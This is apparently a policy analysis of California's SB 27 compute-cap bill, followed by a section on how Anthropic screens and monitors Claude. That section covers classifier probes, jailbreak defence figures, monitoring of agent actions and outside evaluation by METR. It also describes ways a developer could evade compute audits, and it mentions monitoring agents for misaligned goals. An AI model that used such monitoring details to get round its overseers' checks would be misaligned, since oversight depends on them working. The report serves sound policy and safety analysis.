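AB 1 and the federal bills mostly concern what developers must test, report or get approved. SB 27 would limit the research itself, with a cap on research compute and a deployment lag. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it alongside AB 1 on 7 December 2026, and the legislature has yet to consider it.

Supporters of SB 27 want to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. According to Newsweek, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that sponsors the bill, wrote that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he said this was highly uncertain.

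The bill's supporters argue that companies can't slow down voluntarily because a developer that does so alone loses ground to its rivals. At the bill's launch, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that basic safety practices could reduce the danger but that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If a limit binds all the leading developers from the same day, none of them gains much on the others.

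### Who the bill covers and what it leaves blank

The fullest account of the bill is *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by supporters of the bill for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They have also advised the Secure AI Project on the bill's text. They explain that the limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past twelve months.

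At the October 2026 transaction price, $1 billion would rent about 42,000 H100s for a year, 2.5 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

Several of the most important numbers are missing from the bill as introduced.

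| Provision | What the bill sets | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | Starts 1 April 2027; covers training, experiments and AI agents that do research | The percentage |
| Deployment lag | Starts 1 April 2027; runs from the last change to a model's parameters | The length |
| Powers of the Office of Emergency Services | Start in July 2027; include a minimum share of compute for safety | The minimum share |
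| Independent verification of reports | Compulsory from 1 October 2028 | The cost |
| Fines | $1 million or a percentage of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The percentage |

Most new California laws take effect in the January after they pass, so an April start would need a two-thirds urgency vote in each house. The bill would also need the signature of Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect.

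### The research compute cap

The cap is set as a share of the developer's compute rather than a fixed amount. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal published three weeks before the bill, describes a hypothetical developer that uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable without a cap and 20% with one. Both figures are illustrations, not measurements of any company or a forecast of what California will choose.

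On those figures, the developer's research compute would fall by about 70%, and the chips would move to other work. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for all other non-research uses rises from 15% to 29%. The effect on profit would depend on whether customers wanted that much more service and what they would pay for it.

A cap set at a fixed percentage of total compute allows more research compute as the developer buys more chips. Once the developer's total reached 3.3 times its original level, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one, and the developer would have as much research compute as it had before the cap. This would take about ten months if its compute grew 4.1 times a year, which is Kumar and Manning's estimate for the world as a whole. The developer would still have far less research compute than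 it would have had without the cap.

The state could respond by lowering the cap. Focal News reports that the Office of Emergency Services would review both the cap and the lag every quarter. To hold research compute constant at a developer whose total compute grows 4.1 times a year, the office would have to cut a 20% cap to 14% after three months, 10% after six and 5% after a year. Each cut would be a new political decision, and by the end of the year the developer would have to find other uses for 95% of its chips.

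### The deployment lag

The lag applies to each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. For a set period after the last change to the model's parameters, a covered developer may train it further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use its outputs to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called this kind of rule a "waiting period".

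Suppose the legislature chose a three-month wait and a company finished a model on 1 May 2027. Customers could use it the same day, but the company's researchers could not use it to write training code until 1 August. If the company retrained the model slightly on 15 June to fix a fault, the wait would restart and end on 15 September. Companies would have a reason to freeze one copy for research and put later corrections, including safety fixes, into another. This would work only if the law treated the copies as separate models.

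Lifland and colleagues favor combining the cap with the lag because the cap would slow research at once, while the lag would matter most after AI systems had taken over the research. If each model takes a year to build its successor, a three-month lag stretches the cycle from 12 months to 15. If each model takes one month, the same lag stretches the cycle to four months and cuts the number of generations in a year from twelve to three. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

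### Reports, state powers and penalties

Covered developers would publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" showing how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. According to Lifland and colleagues, the reports would also describe what the newest models can do and include surveys of employees, with questions on how much AI speeds up their work. The surveys matter because compute figures alone can't show whether a given amount of research is producing faster progress. But survey answers depend on judgement, and employees may slant them if they know the state will read them.

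From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of AI development by restricting how developers use models that automate AI research, or by requiring them to use a minimum share of their compute to reduce risks. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing speed limits on progress and potentially absolute limits on capabilities. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary based on Becker's press release, adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

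Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by asking a court for an order or a fine. The size of the fine depends heavily on a percentage of revenue that the bill leaves blank. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a rate of 1% would allow $200 million a day for each violation, while 0.01% would allow $2 million. If the legislature chose a very low rate, the $1 million minimum would apply. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute spends about $27 million a day, so a $1 million fine would add less than 4% to that amount, and some companies might treat it as a fee for exceeding the cap.

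### How a developer would account for its compute

A compute cap depends on an accurate count of the compute used. Dean and Larsen describe how a company could report its compute allocation and how an outsider could check the report. Their proposal covers every chip-hour the company uses, which is more demanding than counting the operations in one training run.

The company first logs each job, or workload, in a database. Every entry records the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. The other details depend on the kind of work.

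| Workload | Who ran it | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A named employee or team | Code and datasets; any jobs or AI agents it started; any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model; amount of text; the conversation, if the company keeps it; whether the output feeds into training |
| Running models inside the company | An internal access key | Same as for customers, and any AI research jobs the model launched |
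| Monitoring | A named team | Model; amount of text; which workloads it watched |

One entry in the sample log is for a research job that used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips, a recent Nvidia design, and includes the names of the training program and dataset. Entries are linked, so if a researcher asks an AI agent for help and the agent starts a training run, a reviewer can trace the run to the agent and then to the researcher.

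The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as the "H100-equivalent". If it counted one GB200 as 2.5 H100s, a ratio assumed for illustration, the research job would total 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.

Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the workloads into those that make models more capable and those that don't. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, broken machines and new equipment not yet in use. The table shows what the results might look like. The percentages are Dean and Larsen's example for a company without a cap. The hours are calculated by applying those percentages to a hypothetical company with 100,000 H100-equivalents over two weeks, or 33.6 million chip-hours.

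| Use | Share | Million chip-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 21.5 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 0.7 |
| Other customer use | 19% | 6.4 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 1.3 |
| Other research and development | 4% | 1.3 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 |

The first two rows make up the 66%. If a company trains on its customers' conversations, or even on paraphrases of them, the compute that produced those conversations helped build the next model. Without the second row, a company could generate training data through customer accounts and report it as sales.

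The company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, chip-conversion ratios, estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample, weighted toward larger projects, of about 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. This would let outside researchers judge whether the company had classified its work honestly.

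Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put these disclosures in their SB 53 safety frameworks and later move them to a channel that carries more liability, such as financial reports. They expect the legal risk to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully themselves. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosures.

### Four ways the count can go wrong

What counts as capabilities research is largely a matter of judgement. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Under their definition, a study of why a model gives false answers counts toward the cap, because it may lead to a model that is both more honest and better at science. They admit that a precise definition is hard to write, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing outside the category can improve capabilities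 much.

The broad definition makes cheating harder, but it makes some safety research compete with ordinary research for compute under the same 20% cap. A company under pressure would probably cut the safety project first. The state could require a minimum amount of safety work, but it would have to decide whether a project that advanced both safety and ordinary research counted toward the minimum, the cap or both.

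Measuring compute across different kinds of chips is a more technical problem. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. For example, a company might do research on 100,000 older chips and serve customers on 100,000 newer ones. If it counts each newer chip as two older ones, research takes 33% of its compute. If it counts each as four, research takes 20%. Either count could be defensible, because the newer chip might do arithmetic twice as fast but, with better memory, answer customers four times as fast.

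Companies could similarly choose whether to measure compute by rated capacity or by operations actually performed. Suppose half of a company's identical chips do research at 40% of their rated speed, while the other half serve customers at 10%. Research then takes 50% of the compute by rated capacity but 80% by operations performed. A single conversion table and one rule on utilisation would remove most of this freedom, though the state would have to update the table for each new chip. Companies with only one type of chip have less room to choose, so the current wording also treats competitors unequally.

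Some customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. The log records which account used which model and how much text passed through, but not what the text was about. An auditor can't tell whether a customer was drafting contracts or doing AI research on the developer's behalf. If a fifth of customer use in the capped example fell under such agreements, the auditor couldn't read the content behind about 10% of the developer's compute, half as much as the cap allows for research. Banning these agreements would solve the problem but hurt hospitals, banks and others with good reasons for secrecy.

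An auditor also has to find compute that never entered the log. For the company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, all 33.6 million hours should appear somewhere, and a shortfall would be easy to see if the auditor knew how many chips there were. Machines that a partner rents are much harder to find. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about outside compute and misclassified research, because staff can exploit both without lying outright. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

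They conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a cap would give companies a strong incentive to defeat it. With further measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even against a determined company, but this is a projection for a system nobody has yet tried at this scale. If the error were six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported spending 20% on research could spend 26%, nearly a third more than the law allowed. That would still be well below the 66% in the uncapped example, so imperfect verification could support a large reduction but not a precise one.

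### What the bill's supporters want to change

Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, "quite optimistically", add about a year for safety research and for reaching federal and international agreements. They also list ways it could fail, and they are most worried about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

A covered company could keep its largest models in quarantine and do its AI research with smaller ones. At the October 2026 transaction price, training a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $17 million, which is little for a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research. Suppose the lag were six months and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability in that time. By the end of the lag on a model of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could train an equally capable one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use it immediately. Lifland and colleagues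 believe progress is already fast enough for new small models to beat the older large ones available under the lag. They suggest removing or revising the exemption.

This change would cost small companies nothing because the $1 billion spending test already excludes them. The exemption therefore mainly helps the companies that the bill is meant to slow.

The spending test has a related weakness, because only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. A company with a research budget of $1.5 billion could assign $600 million to smaller models, report $900 million and avoid both limits. It could also let others do the research. A startup may use a leading developer's newest model for AI research from the day the model goes on sale, and none of that work counts toward the developer's cap. If the developer then bought the startup or licensed its results, the research would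 have avoided both limits.

Developers would also have to obey the cap from April 2027 without needing an independent check of their reports until October 2028. The regulator would have no power to audit them during those 18 months, so the state would largely depend on companies' own figures when supporters most want a slowdown. The first reports would give auditors a baseline, and it will take time to find qualified people and agree on methods. Those are reasons to phase in full audits, but not to leave the regulator without any right to inspect.

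Lifland and colleagues fear that the whole bill may come too late. One of them gives a median date of May 2027, a month after the cap would start, for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, and the others give median dates later that year. They all expect very rapid progress. If their forecasts are several years too early, the state will have time to fix the exemption and build an inspection system before the lag matters much.

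Their remaining complaints are about enforcement. The bill has no criminal penalties, and its description of the lag may be too vague for a court to apply. For example, an engineer might use a new model to write software for customers and later reuse the code in a training system. A prosecutor would have to show that the code materially improved the training process, which could be hard if it were only a few hundred lines among millions.

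### The case against the bill

Most of the first reactions Mowshowitz collected came from supporters, including individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One exception was Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who liked other provisions but had mixed feelings about the bill because it measures research by its share of compute.

Capping research at 20% of a developer's compute would hurt developers with few customers more than those with many. A young laboratory that spends 90% of its compute on research would lose 78% of its research compute, while an established company that spends 40% would lose half. The cap would also encourage developers to buy more chips. A developer already at the cap that wanted 10,000 more chips for research would need 50,000 more in total, and the other 40,000 would have to serve customers, do safety work or stand idle. The bill could therefore increase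 spending on data centres while slowing research. An absolute limit would avoid these effects, but a regulator would have to decide how much research the world should have, and a uniform limit would erase the lead of whichever company had invested most.

Critics could also object to giving an emergency agency so much control over an industry. The Office of Emergency Services would have to judge how fast AI capabilities should advance and revise that judgment every quarter. Companies would bear reporting costs without any slowdown if it set the limits too high, while limits set too low would delay better medicines and software along with the dangers. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. Because the bill requires considering milder options, companies could argue in court that this wasn't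 done properly, which protects them from arbitrary decisions but could also delay urgent ones.

Another problem is that the bill would slow five companies but not developers that spend less than $1 billion or are outside California's jurisdiction. The leaders can absorb some delay if they are a year or more ahead, but if they are only a few months ahead, a year's delay could put a company with weaker safeguards in front. Newsweek reports Becker's reply that nobody wins the race by building "a system we can neither understand nor control". That is persuasive if the fastest developers are the main source of danger, but it doesn't address the worry that a less careful developer will build the same system slightly later.

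Mowshowitz expects some critics to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since the limits apply to them and not to their smaller rivals. The complaint fits a licensing system better than this bill. The cap would affect newer companies only if they spent more than $1 billion a year on research, though a company just below that line would have a strong reason not to grow.

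Congress may settle the matter before California does. If it overrode state laws, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes, state limits on research compute would be an obvious target. A national cap would also cover developers with no ties to California. Mowshowitz replies that waiting for a federal bill is no longer credible when self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Opponents who doubt that forecast have much less reason to accept a hurried state law whose main numbers are still missing.

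## The compute used to evaluate and monitor Claude

SB 27 would make the largest developers publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic, which develops Claude, released some of these figures in September 2026, though no law required it to. Its researchers have been reporting how much compute it takes to screen customers' requests since January 2025. Most of the numbers are the company's own estimates, but they are the closest thing to a public record of how much compute monitoring uses in practice.

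### One request from prompt to deletion

A programmer at an insurance company might ask Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to find the bug in code that checks passwords. The request is harmless, but an intruder could ask something similar.

The first check happens while Claude is still working. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a "probe" uses numbers Claude has already computed while processing the conversation to score it for likely misuse. If the score is high, a separate, smaller language model also scores the exchange, and the system averages the two scores to decide whether to let the answer through. Anthropic calls these classifiers "constitutional" because they learn from examples that a model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The system on any particular Claude model may differ in detail.

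Anthropic then stores the programmer's conversation for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which has applied since 9 June 2026 to prompts and answers involving Fable 5.2 or a similarly capable model. Automated systems search the stored text for misuse that becomes visible only across many requests, such as an espionage campaign. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversation. If the systems flag it, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access. After 30 days the company deletes the text, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

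| Step | Applies to | Main resource |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Every exchange | Almost no extra compute |
| Second classifier | Exchanges the probe finds suspicious | Compute |
| Logging | Every exchange with a covered model | Storage |
| Search for patterns | Stored exchanges | Compute |
| Human review | Some flagged exchanges | Staff |

Storage is cheap. If customers exchanged a trillion tokens a day with the covered models, at about four bytes each, 30 days of text would fill 120 terabytes. Keeping it would cost less than $3,000 a month at an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month. Encryption, backups and access logs would multiply that cost, but even a hundredfold increase would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

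Human review is limited because software does most of the sorting. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, summarises figures Anthropic has published for the AI agents that work on its own systems. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a person. If each takes half an hour to review, that is 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. The proportions for customers' conversations could be quite different, since outsiders have more reason to misuse a model than Anthropic's staff do.

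### How screening became cheaper

In Anthropic's first paper on the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked what the user typed and another checked Claude's answers. To estimate the cost, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens each classifier would process, and priced them at the rates customers pay for Claude models. The classifier that checked answers produced a score rather than text, so its only cost was for input tokens.

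*Exstill* (2026), a review of how the leading companies screen their traffic, reports results for both generations of classifiers. The first generation added 23.7% to the cost of inference and cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It estimates an overhead of about 1% for the newer system.

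| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 23.7% of inference cost | About 1% of compute |
| Traffic used for the estimate | 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges | Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Effect on refusals | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% of harmless requests refused |

For every $100 million a year that a company spends on inference, the added compute cost falls from about $24 million to $1 million. The first version would have produced about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, while the newer one refused about 500 harmless requests per million during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Each wrong refusal loses the company some goodwill and perhaps a customer, and the compute figures don't include those losses.

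The columns are not strictly comparable, because the 23.7% is a ratio of prices and the 1% is a share of compute. The overhead also depends on the size of the main model. For a classifier of fixed size, doubling the main model's size halves the overhead. A larger main model alone could hardly explain a drop from 24% to 1%, but the change in design can.

The biggest saving comes from not running the expensive classifier on everything. Suppose it has a quarter as many active parameters as the main model. If it reads every token, it adds about 25% to the compute. If a probe passes on only 4% of the traffic, it adds 1%. (These numbers are illustrative, picked to land near the published ones.)

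The probe itself adds very little compute because it uses internal numbers the main model has already computed. If it multiplies a million of these numbers per token by weights and sums the results, it needs about two million operations, compared with 4 × 10^11 for a 200-billion-parameter model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the best probe resisted attacks nearly as well as separate classifiers, including one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, when the researchers set each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

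The probe is cheap to run, but it was trained on example conversations scored by a larger, more expensive classifier built on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Each probe also uses the internal numbers of one specific model, so Anthropic has to train another when it changes the model. The new design therefore replaces much of the cost of screening each customer request with a one-time cost for each model, which favours developers with a lot of traffic.

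Other developers use similar methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images. The system's first stage used little compute and rejected most candidates before the more compute-intensive stages ran. The paper also cites research in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

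Anthropic's 1% figure covers a narrower job than checking agents for misaligned behaviour, so it does not apply to monitoring in general. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI watches for such behaviour whenever customers' copies of its Astra model use tools, and that OpenAI describes the compute cost as significant. Checking whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal may require reading a long series of actions and interpreting them together.

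### What customers object to

The main cost to Anthropic of keeping conversations is lost sales. Before June 2026, many businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic processed their text without storing it. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because the 30-day retention rule conflicted with privacy requirements, including the EU's data protection law.

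Part of the obstacle was administrative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. It may also have internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data, and some information, such as privileged legal documents, may be open only to people with particular clearances. If these requirements deterred a single hospital group that would have spent $10 million a year on Claude, the lost revenue would be about 300 times the yearly storage bill estimated above.

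In response, Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and sends any warning to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the data. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

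The arrangement moves some costs to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team now has to assign people to handle the alerts. This may take little extra effort at a large bank, which already monitors its employees' computers, but a small clinic might have nobody to do it.

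Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer's interests match Anthropic's. If a thief steals a company's login details, the company wants to know at once, and its staff can quickly tell the thief's requests from an employee's. This works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the alert then goes to the people responsible. Keeping records in many separate accounts could also make it harder to investigate an attack that uses several customers' accounts, although Anthropic's software still does the detection.

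Anthropic also agreed to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system is ready. The company had defended the 30-day rule by arguing that some attacks cannot be detected one conversation at a time, so by its own reasoning it accepted weaker detection for these customers. They probably pose less risk than the average anonymous account, and Anthropic would otherwise have lost their business.

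Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was offering an alternative to Anthropic's data retention, which would detect dangerous patterns without access to sensitive customer data. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that the underlying problem was misuse spread across several conversations. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Once one leading developer offers to detect such misuse without keeping the data, its rivals have more difficulty persuading customers to accept retention.

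### The 6% figure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much AI research Claude does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Claude led about 26% of the measured research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company included compute allocation partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

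Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure does not measure the cost of complying with safety laws.

Anthropic calculates safety research as a share of its research and development compute, rather than of all the compute it uses. That total excludes serving customers and would normally exclude classifiers that check customers' messages. In Dean and Larsen's breakdown of a hypothetical company, research and development uses 68% of all compute, including 4% for research that doesn't improve capabilities. That 4% of all compute is 5.9% of research and development compute, close to Anthropic's figure. Safeguard classifiers use another 4% of all compute, which the research figure leaves out.

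Most safety research isn't a legal duty either. A company may study why models deceive people because it expects to need the answer for its next product, or because its founders care about the question. None of the laws in force requires a minimum share of compute for such work, though SB 27 would let California set one. The EU's duty to evaluate models may account for some of a developer's safety compute, but a single percentage doesn't show how much.

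The figure also does not measure the effort put into safety research. According to IT之家, Anthropic says this research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team of 50 people who read transcripts and design tests may use fewer chips than one engineer running a large experiment. The figure depends on the week chosen, too. If other research had used enough extra compute to raise that week's total by half, perhaps because of a large training run, the same safety work would have been 4% of the total. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

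### Why tests need more compute

Evaluation costs are rising because AI agents can now work on a problem for hours, and a test that stops them early may miss what they can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* by giving agents different token budgets and recording how many tasks they completed.

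The models looked considerably weaker with small token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. In a larger exercise, no model with fewer than 30 million tokens broke into a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On two public sets of programming tasks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

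AISI also estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the first result would greatly underestimate the length of task the models could complete.

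Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a token budget that was more than enough last year may be too small now. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in line with the time a person would take, or a little more slowly. It had earlier found that time horizons on these cybersecurity tasks double every 4.7 months. If both trends hold, the token budget for testing a model at the limit of its abilities has to grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year. This is a rough projection from two kinds of task, and models may learn to work with fewer tokens.

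The table shows the estimated cost of running the illustrative model with 200 billion active parameters for 1,000 attempts, for instance ten at each of 100 tasks. The estimates use the October 2026 transaction price and the same 40% utilisation as for training.

| Tokens per attempt | FLOP for 1,000 attempts | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 10^21 | $1,900 |
| 50 million | 2 × 10^22 | $38,000 |
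| 1 billion | 4 × 10^23 | $760,000 |

The billion-token row is plausible, since a recent model used up to that many tokens on one of Epoch AI's tests, which asks models to rebuild existing software from scratch. Actual costs would be higher than those in the table, perhaps several times higher, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text than when training. The largest figure in the table is only 0.4% of the rental cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, but a developer also has to repeat tests on different versions of the model and in several areas of risk, so the total could reach a few per cent.

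Time may be a bigger constraint. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, an agent would need nearly six days to work through 50 million tokens in one attempt, though it can reread old text much faster than it writes new text. Running attempts in parallel doesn't shorten the longest one. If every test had to finish before release, or before staff could use the model, the wait would add to the developer's costs.

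More compute does not always improve results. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. AISI is looking for the smallest budget that gives a reliable answer and for ways to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. Until it succeeds, laws that require "state-of-the-art" evaluation, such as the EU's, leave developers to argue about whether a test ran long enough.

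### Letting METR inside

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that can't be settled by testing a finished model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

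That amounts to about 28 weeks of one person's work, which would cost about $215,000 at the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's employees also spent time on interviews, preparing data and deciding what METR could publish. Nobody has estimated the cost of that time, but it might well exceed the evaluators' salaries, because the people who can explain a frontier training run are among the company's highest-paid employees.

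METR had broad access, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic announced wider access on 15 October, when the assessment was almost over. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team.

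Publication was harder to negotiate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

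METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outside researchers can't properly check the estimate and have to trust METR, because so much of the evidence is redacted to protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. A compulsory assessment would face the same conflict between protecting secrets and allowing outside checks. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would have assessors' reports published only in redacted form.

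For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. An auditor who lacked this access and checked only whether Anthropic had written the promised report probably would not have raised this possibility.

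### What the law adds

Whether an activity is a compliance cost depends on what the company would do without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, but timing offers some evidence, since a measure the company adopted before a duty applied is less likely to be a result of that duty.

| Activity | Legal position in late 2026 | Reasons to think Anthropic would do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifiers | No explicit duty; they can help meet the EU's duty to reduce risks, and SB 53 enforces promises in a framework | In use since May 2025, before either law's duties applied |
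| 30-day retention | No explicit duty in the EU, California, New York or Illinois laws on frontier models | Its own policy from June 2026, since relaxed |
| Evaluation before release | Required in the EU; in California the developer chooses the tests | Part of a safety policy that dates from 2023 |
| Embedded evaluators | Not compulsory; the EU's voluntary Code normally expects outside evaluators to have access | A public commitment in September 2026 |
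| Compute snapshot | Not compulsory; SB 27 would require monthly reports | Published without a legal duty |

Dates alone can't prove whether regulation led Anthropic to act, because a company can prepare for a law it sees coming. The EU had adopted the AI Act a year before Anthropic deployed its classifiers, and governments can also apply pressure without a statute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) attributes METR's access partly to Anthropic's own commitment and partly to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

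Even if the law caused none of this spending, it could make the spending harder to stop, because SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises in their frameworks or publicly revise them. A company has little reason to drop a classifier that adds 1% to compute, but much more reason to loosen data retention. Anthropic loosened its retention policy within months of introducing it, after banks and hospitals objected. A legal duty would therefore affect retention more than classifiers, but it would also force developers to turn away some of the customers with the strictest privacy rules.

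## The Claude models of 2026 as a test of compute as a measure of risk

Every law and bill described so far uses training compute to pick out the models or developers that need attention. If dangerous models can fall below the threshold, developers will evaluate and report on the wrong ones. In December 2026 Anthropic released figures on its own models that can be used to test whether training compute is a good measure of risk.

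### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler base their argument on a chain of correlations. A model trained with more compute makes smaller errors when it predicts text. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. People also rely more on a more capable model, so its failures matter more.

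Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an "imperfect proxy for risk", but they prefer it as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it spares most small firms. Capability tests come closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can run them before the model exists. If a law requires a precaution based on compute alone, the developer should be able to drop it once tests show it is unnecessary.

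Heim and Koessler also considered compute hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold ends up with a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. This holds only while the architecture and training method stay the same. They knew that better methods would weaken the link between compute and capability, but thought this might happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. They were partly answering the researSara Hooker, who had warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

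If a first filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody may test that model at all. Anthropic's figures concern the second kind of mistake.

### What Anthropic disclosed

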